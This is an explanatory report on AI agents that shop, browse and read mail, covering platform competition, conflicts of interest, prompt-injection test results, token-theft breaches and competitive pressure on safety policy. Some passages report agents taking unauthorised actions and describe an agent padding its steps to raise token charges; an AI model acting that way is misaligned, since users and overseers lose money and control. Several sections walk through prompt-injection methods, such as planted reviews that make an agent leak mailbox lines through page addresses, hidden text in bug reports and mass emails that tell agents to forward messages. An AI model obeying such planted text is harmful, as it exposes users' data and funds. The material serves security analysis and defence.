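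OpenAI was still steering its business tools towards discovery in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). Three weeks later it returned to payments with Wallet, the purchasing feature in Dots. Unlike Instant Checkout, Wallet lets the agent search and fill in forms as well as pay, but it is too new to show whether people want this.

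### The browser as a starting point

A company that owns the browser chooses which search engine or assistant answers first. It can also see what people do on other companies' sites, as Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* pointed out in October 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. A browser that handles logins also makes it easier for an agent to shop. Atlas was free, but only paying customers could use agent mode, which let ChatGPT click and type for them.

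OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser lasted less than ten months and was released only for Macs. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the day it would stop working. OpenAI's James Sun said that getting people to change their browser was much harder than adding features to the one they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026). Google's Chrome carried 73.2% of the world's web traffic at about the time Atlas appeared, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic AI browsers face a towering barrier to entry*.

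OpenAI is shutting down its Atlas browser without reducing what its agents can reach. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the ChatGPT desktop app gained a browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and that a second browser runs on OpenAI's computers for longer tasks. Chrome users can add ChatGPT as an extension. The app may be a better starting point than a browser, since people who use ChatGPT on a phone open it 7.8 times a day on average, more often than people open the leading browsers.

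Perplexity at first limited its browser, Comet, to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, but made it free worldwide in October 2025, as Zonebourse reported in *Perplexity AI rend gratuit son navigateur intelligent Comet*. Two months earlier it had offered to buy Chrome for $34.5 billion. Making Comet free suggests that Perplexity now values it more for the users and searches it brings in than for subscription income. By March 2026 the browser ran on Windows, Mac, Android and iPhone, with Perplexity as the default search engine, according to Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet*.

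Perplexity also faces lawsuits over its browser, Comet. Amazon has sued to stop Comet from shopping on its site. In late November 2026, users filed a proposed class action alleging that the browser sent their browsing histories to Perplexity even after they had opted out (Kim, 2026, *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*).

### The advantage of owning a platform

The failure of Atlas fits the argument in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) that the firms that already own browsers, phones and shops will also dominate agents. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft can put an agent in front of billions of existing users. They also hold records of how those users work and shop, which help to train better agents. People may prefer an agent from a company they already deal with, and a platform can buy or obstruct a newcomer that threatens it.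 Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar add that OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves.

Google's Gemini is the best example of a company gaining from platform integration. Its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites rose from 2.31% to 9% in the year to April 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from over 84% to below 77%. The head of the web-traffic firm Statcounter (2026) credited Google's decision to build Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. Google's models also improved that year, so better answers may explain part of the rise. Visits sent to other sites are also only a rough measure of use. Meta had quicker success with its Muse app, which overtook ChatGPT to top Apple's App Store ten days after launch (PYMNTS, *Meta's Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout*, 2026).

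Microsoft is the counterexample, because it builds its Copilot assistant into Windows, yet months of growth in Copilot's web traffic during 2025 did not raise its market share, according to Windows Latest (2026). Traffic then fell 19% in December, probably because of the holidays, since most rivals' traffic fell too. Web traffic also excludes people who use Copilot inside Windows or Office. Still, the case suggests that building an assistant into a platform may not be enough to make people choose it.

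Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in half a year without owning a phone operating system, office suite or social network. But 48% of that revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run those marketplaces and sell competing AI models. Owning the route to customers seems to matter in selling to businesses as well as to consumers, even if it doesn't decide which model succeeds.

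### Whose interests does the agent serve?

Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle light, one for €36 and the other for €40, and the second shop pays the agent's developer a 5% commission. If the agent buys from the second shop, the developer earns €2 and the user pays €4 more than she had to. She is unlikely to notice, because she used the agent to avoid comparing prices herself.

Kapoor and colleagues fear that "platform agents" will act like platforms, which stand between buyer and seller and take something from both, rather than like lawyers, who represent one side. An agent could favour the platform's own products, or those of companies that advertise with it or share revenue. It would also have far more information about its user than a recommender does, which would make manipulation more effective and switching to another agent harder. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents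 Work For?*, which presents a report by Sally Hubbard, raises a related worry about prices, since an agent that buys airline tickets may have better information than the airline about what its user is willing to pay.

Southern (2026) found in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT's shopping results increasingly come from shops that send OpenAI their product catalogues directly. OpenAI may be favouring these shops, or it may use their catalogues because they are more likely to have the right price and stock. Users cannot easily tell which explanation applies. Either way, a shop that sends no catalogue may become harder to find, even when it has the better offer.

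The companies respond mostly with promises and controls. OpenAI promises that ads will not affect ChatGPT's answers, but this does not cover the choice of which shops' catalogues to use. With Wallet's approval step, users can catch a wrong item more easily than they can notice that they missed a better offer. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention advertising, so Anthropic's main incentive appears to be payments from its customers.

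Chan makes a stronger case for the companies, arguing that people will prefer agents they can control, so developers have a commercial reason to offer spending limits, previews of the agent's next actions, and ways to undo them. He adds that the incentive is incomplete, because a company could set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button for certain actions.

Charging the user directly removes the conflict with advertisers but creates a smaller one. A developer that charges by the token earns more when its agent takes 60 steps on a job that needs 30. Competition limits this, as Anthropic's claim about cheaper tasks suggests. A business can also notice the waste by checking its bills, but a household buying one bicycle light has no such check.

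Hubbard wants the law to give AI agents the duties of loyalty that human agents such as lawyers and estate agents owe their clients. Kapoor and colleagues prefer "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and answer only to the user. They propose broad public access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own. Paying for the computing is the hardest part of the proposal, because 95% of ChatGPT's users now pay nothing and would have to start paying or rely on a public body to pay for them.

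## What does the added access expose, and how often do attacks succeed?

An agent that can read a mailbox, open live web pages and pay for things gives an attacker more to gain than a chatbot does. The attacker can trick the model into misusing its access, or steal the access and never deal with the model at all. AI developers have measured the tricks closely, but most of the damage on public record seems to come from the thefts. (Agents sometimes overstep with no attacker involved, which is a separate problem.)

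### From a planted review to a leaked email

In the bicycle light errand, the assistant finds the receipt in the user's mailbox and then opens several shops' pages. Suppose an attacker has posted a review on one of those pages that includes instructions for AI assistants. If the model treats those instructions as part of its task, it may leak a line from the mailbox by putting it in the address of the next page it opens, or choose a €39 light when a €25 one would do. In both cases, the user may get a normal-looking answer.

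People often cannot see the planted text. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes security tests that the team at IBM Research ran on two commercial agent products in 2025. One product helped programmers fix reported faults. The testers hid instructions in a fault report using formatting that the website does not display. The agent read the instructions, but the programmer who approved the job saw nothing unusual. The product's developers had relied on that approval as a safeguard.

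A database can avoid a similar problem by receiving commands and customers' typed text through separate channels, so it never runs the text as a command. A language model has only one channel, so developers mark which parts came from the user and which from a web page, and they train the model to give the user's words priority. But the model learns this as a tendency from examples, and nothing in the program enforces it, so an attacker can search for wording that the examples didn't cover. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the security firm Gray Swan, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

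Training a model to ignore every instruction in a page or email would make it much less useful, because users ask assistants to follow a recipe, fill in a form according to its notes, or do what a colleague's email asks. To decide whether to act on a sentence in an email, the model therefore has to infer what the user wanted. This is one reason to take seriously OpenAI's admission in December 2025, recalled in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

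Training models to resist attacks does help, though. OpenAI trains its models against attacks generated by an automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of safety and ability tests published with the model, says that the share of planted-text attacks that succeeded in an internal test fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with the new model. The model had trained against the same kind of attacker, so tests that use other people's attacks are more informative.

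### One attempt and a hundred

An attack that works once in 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, an attack with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *n* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even at a success rate of one in 1,000, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 tries.

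Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. In November 2025 Gray Swan tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and more than 99% within 100. The difference is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so attacks on the easy ones succeed early and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail.

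An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing specific targets. If the attack works once in 1,000 tries, a million such emails read by agents would lead to 1,000 successful attacks on average. The attacker would have to send more than a million emails to get that many, because spam filters would block some and some recipients wouldn't use agents.

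### Success rates in 2026

The most useful public figures come from contests. In one run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with planted instructions, in 41 scenarios that included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and the rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported the results, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security.

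Gray Swan built a standard test from attacks in its contests that had worked on several models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results from a version with about 1,800 attacks designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. The test estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with the same kind of figure for newer models.

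| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |

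Nemotron is an Nvidia model that anyone can download and run. The tracker found that such open models were generally easier to manipulate, which matters to companies that build and host their own cheap agents on them.

A single attack attempt fooled Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when Fable 5.1 operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used other tools. An assistant that shops by clicking through websites is doing the first kind of task, where attacks succeeded most often.

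The September figures are reasonably comparable because Gray Swan tested both companies' models with almost identical attacks. However, it tested the Claude models without Anthropic's dedicated prompt injection filters and GPT-6 Astra with safeguards switched on, so those filters don't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had targeted directly, because people tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting, which makes those models look worse.

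The test becomes harder as Gray Swan adds new attacks. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave the attack success rate within 15 attempts as 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September the rates were 4.8% and 27.0%, probably mostly because the newer version of the test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The December figures may have shifted in the same way. Google's models led the tracker with Anthropic's "close behind", so Anthropic's best result there was apparently no better than 2.5%, even though Fable 5.1 had reached 1.0% three months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released new models since September.

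Even so, models have clearly improved. Attackers succeeded within ten attempts a third of the time against Opus 4.5 in late 2025, but only 0.7% of the time against Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The two tests used different attacks, so the fiftyfold difference is only a rough guide. In a test that used identical attacks on both models, they succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against its predecessor.

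Before the tracker, buyers had little to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. OpenAI reported an internal test of connectors, while Anthropic reported results from an outside benchmark, an automated attack tool and its own browser test. Meta published no such document for a closed model.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic's browser test used a fixed set of attacks, so it measures only how well a model resists attacks that someone has already invented. The test made ten attempts in each of 110 web environments. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded with safeguards off and none succeeded with them on. One safeguard inspects what the agent reads and another can block its next action, so an attacker has to get past both. But professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for Fable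 5.1. With only 110 environments, zero successes is also compatible with a true failure rate of 2 or 3% of environments.

Anthropic therefore also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan, called Shade, which trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. In 40 coding scenarios, a new, stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. A filter that inspects incoming text cut the success rate to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Against Opus 5, which looks robust in the table above, Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without the filter and 18.21% with it.

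One safeguard made this result worse. To stop users from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, Anthropic blocks it from some cybersecurity work and passes requests that look like such work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to these attacks. The system passed on about 64% of the requests in the coding test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

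Attack success has fallen much more in computer use. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 system card, 17.8% of first attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those shares match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and the computer-use test in the September card also has 14. In that test, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and broke two of the 14 scenarios.

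Whether 200 attempts is realistic depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The detection argument is weaker for products that anyone can use. Eykholt and colleagues noted that an attacker could practise on the publicly available programming assistant in a project of their own, where the assistant's replies explained why an attempt had failed. The attacker could then use the refined attack once against the real target, who would see only that attempt.

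Attackers who talk to a model directly can also succeed much more often by persisting, even when first attempts rarely work. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's tests of 15 models from five companies, using single harmful prompts and conversations in which the attacker rephrased and escalated. The success rate rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% with conversations for GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Only Amazon's three Nova models were more vulnerable to single prompts. These tests are closer to jailbreaking than to planted text, so they are weak evidence about how often a malicious review would fool a shopping agent.

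### Stolen keys

Some attackers don't need to fool a model because they can use stolen access tokens. When a user connects an assistant to her mailbox, the mail service gives the assistant's software a token, a string of characters that the software presents in place of a password. Anyone with a copy can usually use it until it expires or someone cancels it. They don't need a password or login code because the user has already logged in. An AI company with thousands of customers may hold a token for each of them, so one break-in can give an attacker access to all their accounts.

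This happened in August 2025 to Drift, an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft sells to businesses for talking to visitors on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Attackers stole Drift's tokens and used them for about ten days to copy data from the Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The attackers then searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other systems, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. They didn't have to trick the chat agent, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft.

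In April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts other companies' websites, disclosed that an attacker had reached some of its internal systems through Context.ai, a small AI company. Vercel itself had not bought Context.ai's office assistant, but an employee had connected it to a work Google account and, according to Context.ai, granted every permission it requested. After breaking into Context.ai, the attacker used that connection to take over the employee's account.

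Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal keys. In February 2026 someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular programming agent, that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on programmers' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that text planted in a public bug report could make the AI system Cline used to sort such reports expose Cline's publishing keys.

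OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers or rented servers and connect to their mail, messages and files. The person who installs it is responsible for its security, whereas AI developers handle security for ChatGPT and Claude. If the owner leaves its controls open to the internet, a stranger may be able to give the agent orders directly, with all the access the owner gave it. SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates the security of companies, counted at least 220,000 OpenClaw installations at risk. Nobody knows how many of them have been targeted, and some may be test machines with nothing in them. But the count is far larger than the number of known victims of any attack on an AI agent, and attackers can find such installations by scanning the internet automatically.

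The second product IBM's team tested, a professional tool that let users build their own agents, had similar faults. Its computing environment put no limits on outgoing connections, held sensitive files, and kept data from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to reach data another had left behind. Its makers had assumed users would add their own protection before putting an agent to serious use.

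### Too much permission

How much a thief or a tricked model can take depends on how much access the company has granted. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations said they give AI agents more privileges than necessary. 79% said agents create routes into their systems that are hard to monitor, and only 22% said they apply their access rules consistently. Nobody checked these answers against the organisations' actual settings, and people who worry about security may have been more likely to respond. Still, staff have little reason to exaggerate their employer's carelessness, so excessive access is probably common.

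Of the 600 organisations with data breaches in IBM's 2025 study, 13% reported one involving an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% therefore describes fewer than 80 organisations, and there is no comparison group. If most companies have weak controls, as the Cloud Security Alliance's 22% suggests, then most companies with an incident will have weak controls too, even if weak controls play no part in causing incidents. The figure is consistent with poor access control leading to breaches, but it can't be used to estimate how many incidents better controls would prevent.

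Limiting access should reduce the damage from a breach. A Drift token that could read only the names of sales contacts would not have exposed support requests with passwords in them. In Choi's model of a company's decision, wider access adds to the damage from a breach where controls lag behind. Companies can avoid this added damage by giving each system only the data and powers its task requires. Choi cautions that neither survey shows whether more capable AI systems actually receive wider access.

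### Losses and the number of users

The known losses are small relative to the more than a billion people who use AI systems. The victims in the Drift case were hundreds of organisations. Many of them lost mostly business contact details, so it would be wrong to multiply their number by $4.88 million, IBM's figure for the average cost of a data breach in 2024. No public case of prompt injection against ordinary users comes close to the scale that the test results suggest is possible.

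As a rough illustration, suppose 100 million people use an agent that can read their mail, and 1% of them encounter one well-made planted instruction in a year. At Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.1%, the attack would succeed against 1,000 people, or one user in 100,000. At the 4.7% rate that Opus 4.5 had in late 2025, the number would be 47,000. A company that moves its users to a cheaper, weaker model could undo a year of progress even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

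The 1% is a guess, and it matters as much as the success rate. The true figure may be much lower today, since criminals can still make money from ordinary phishing emails and many users have not connected a mailbox or a payment card. It would probably rise as agents handle more purchases. Reported losses are also a poor measure of real ones. A user who pays €39 for a bicycle light she could have bought for €25 may never notice, and one whose password leaks through an assistant may blame something else when the thief uses it months later.

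## How does competition shape decisions about access?

Critics often argue that rivalry pushes AI companies to connect their systems to the web and to private accounts too early and with overly loose limits. The claim is plausible, because agents with wide access bring in more revenue and a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. But it is hard to test, because companies rarely explain why they launched a product when they did, and the best-documented cases concern how fast companies train and release models rather than what they let those models access.

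### A market worth 100

Suppose two firms each have an agent that can read a user's mail and shop on the live web. Both know that attackers still fool these agents too often and that another year of work would fix most of the problem. The market is worth 100. If both firms ship at the same time, each gets 50. If one ships now and the other waits, the first gets 70 and the other gets 30. Shipping now also brings an expected loss of 15 from security breaches. The table gives one firm's result in each case.

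| | Rival waits | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 50 | 30 |
| Firm ships early | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

Each firm does better by shipping early, whatever its rival does, so both ship early and get 35 each. If both had waited, they would have got 50 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither firm is careless about security.

Shipping early raises a firm's market share by 20 points, from 50 to 70 if its rival waits and from 30 to 50 if its rival also ships early. It is no longer worthwhile once the expected breach cost exceeds 20, and legal liability could push the cost that high. Firms would also wait if shipping early won them fewer customers. If some customers avoid a firm that rushed, so that the early firm takes only 60 and the cautious one keeps 40, shipping early gains 10 points but carries an expected breach cost of 15,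 and both firms wait.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the cost of checking an AI system's work. Having AI do a task costs less as computing gets cheaper, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper. As this gap widens, firms can profit from deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. In the bicycle light errand, the user can check in seconds that the agent ordered the right light, but finding out whether it leaked a line of her mail to one of the shops could take longer than doing the errand herself. The paper is theoretical, so it offers a reason firms might rush, but no evidence that they did.

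### The order of launches

The first race to connect chatbots to the web took place in early 2023. In February, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft's event. In March, OpenAI released plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services and, for some users, browse the web. An article on techyes describes fears that the plug-ins would create unpredictable new ways to cause harm. That month, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter urging laboratories to pause the development of their most advanced systems. Prompt injection was already publicly known when the companies connected their chatbots, as Willison had named it the previous September.

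The best evidence that rivalry changed a decision in 2023 comes from inside Microsoft. In April of that year, the New York Times reported that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had told colleagues it would be a fatal mistake to worry at that moment about things they could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product tends to win in the long run. His reasoning matches the two-firm example, and he had a part in the decision. OpenAI did fix one problem later, switching off ChatGPT's browsing in July 2023 after finding that it sometimes displayed the full text of pages against publishers' wishes, and restoring it in September.

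The launches of 2025 and 2026 gave agents much wider access, because an agent in a user's browser can act on any site where the user is logged in.

| Date | Product | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Perplexity's Comet browser | Subscribers paying $200 a month |
| August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome | 1,000 testers |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser | Mac users, with agent mode for paying customers |
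| January 2026 | Google's "auto browse" agent in Chrome | Paying subscribers in the United States |

Companies launched four similar products within seven months, possibly because they were competing. But models became good enough at clicking through websites at about the same time, so the companies might have launched close together even if none had been watching the others.

The order of the launches is more informative than their speed. Perplexity, a start-up with few existing customers to lose, launched first, and Google, which owns the dominant browser, launched last. This is the expected order if waiting does little harm to a company whose users are unlikely to leave. But Google may instead have launched last because it needed time to build safeguards. It described its plans for them in December 2025, including a second model that checks each action the agent proposes, and launched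 the following month.

Anthropic's launch is evidence against the simple claim that competition pushes companies into quick general releases. In its own pre-launch tests of its browser extension, attackers succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic judged the 11.2% rate too high for a general release and limited the extension to a small group, even though the rival browser Comet was already on sale. OpenAI, by contrast, put Atlas on general release in October.

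Atlas, which OpenAI closed within ten months, also shows that moving early can be worth little. In the two-firm example, a case like Atlas would make the prize of 20 much smaller. Companies can't know this in advance, though, so a firm that fears losing the market may ship even if its fear turns out to be wrong.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

Some companies have rules that account for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

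The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivals' conduct to affect its own safeguards, but not that a rival's release has ever led it to loosen one. It covers severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so it would not normally apply to a decision to let ChatGPT read a mailbox.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. In 2023 it promised to hold back models that were too dangerous for its safeguards, and to define each level of protection before it reached the level below. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level in May 2025 without defining the fourth as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had already replaced the 2023 approach. This exchange doesn't show that competition was the reason for the change, although the policy loosened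 as the market grew more crowded.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. Among the public cases, this is the clearest example of competition changing a safety rule, because a senior decision-maker gave it as the reason at the time. But the rule concerned the training of powerful models, so applying the same reasoning to Anthropic's decisions about connectors or browsing is an inference.

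### Warnings to Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence of competitive pressure because investors can sue a company that misleads them. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits. More than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. A company that releases its next model two months late may therefore lose customers during those months.

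Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak puts at nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that most of Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. This risk adds to the pressure to find new work for its agents, and tighter limits on their access would make that harder.

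In a more unusual warning, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the two-firm example, suppose the public blames both firms for a breach, so 5 of the 15 in breach costs falls on the rival. A firm that ships alone then gets 60, and its cautious rival gets 25. If both ship, each still gets 35. The gain from shipping early doubles from 5 to 10, whatever the rival does. Caution protects a firm less because the firm still pays for part of its rival's breaches.

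Risk warnings are weak evidence about particular decisions. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. The list includes things that might happen as well as things that have. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

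The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted the company's claim in the filing that it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to build better AI. A company that believes this can't easily let a competitor get ahead for long.

### Security as a selling point

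Competition can also reward caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. He also warns there that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

Amodei has described how competition can spread responsible practices through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in adopting it. He says customers sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of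 how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to keep up with the leaders to influence them, which makes them go faster.

Businesses are the customers most likely to pay for security, because they have staff who can read test results and because a leak from one connected assistant can expose the records of thousands of their customers. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic tries to attract businesses by stressing its attention to safety. OpenAI offers its stored-page search to organisations with strict data rules, which suggests that some customers want a version with less access.

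Security helps a developer win customers only if buyers can compare it across products, which Gray Swan's public tracker now lets them do. That gives developers ranked near the bottom a commercial reason to improve, which they lacked when nobody could see how they compared.

It is unclear how much more buyers will pay for security. Open models, which Gray Swan found generally easier to manipulate, processed more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Many programmers evidently accepted the added risk in return for a lower price, or didn't know about it. Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the spending on the platform. Its customers may have been paying for better answers, stronger security or both, and Vercel's figures don't show which.

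There is better evidence that a company will slow its products for security while its rivals keep selling theirs. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after its agents took unauthorised actions in 2026, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

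Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect it against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It had already held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

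Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot check the length of Anthropic's training delay because they never saw the original schedule. The author believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the products that brought in revenue that quarter arrived on time, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The delays do show that companies will give up some speed for security, though most lasted weeks, and several followed an embarrassing incident, when the expected harm from another breach would have looked much greater.

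### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed to the American government. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the most advanced AI development, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

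The signers matter because they help make the decisions that the statement describes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to the dilemma in the example above, since slowing down together may be safer but slowing down alone risks defeat. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These shares are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The signers disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one.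 John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in.

The statement concerns the speed of AI research, so it is only indirect evidence about internet access. It also leaves out a way for rivals to hold back without a formal agreement. Suppose the two firms face the same choice every year, and each will wait as long as the other does. Each firm gets 50 a year while both wait. A firm that ships early gets 55 that year, but if its rival then ships early every year, it gets 35 a year from then on. It gains 5 once and loses 15 every year afterwards. In this example, both firms will keep waiting if they value next year's money at least a quarter as much as this year's.

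Mutual restraint works only if each firm can see what the others are doing and expects to compete with them for years. Firms can compare product access fairly easily, since anyone can open a rival's assistant and see whether it asks before paying. But outsiders can't see what a laboratory's agents can access during training. The second condition fails if companies believe that a short lead will decide the competition permanently, which is close to what Anthropic told its investors about using AI to build better AI. Restraint is also harder with more competitors, because any one of them can end it.

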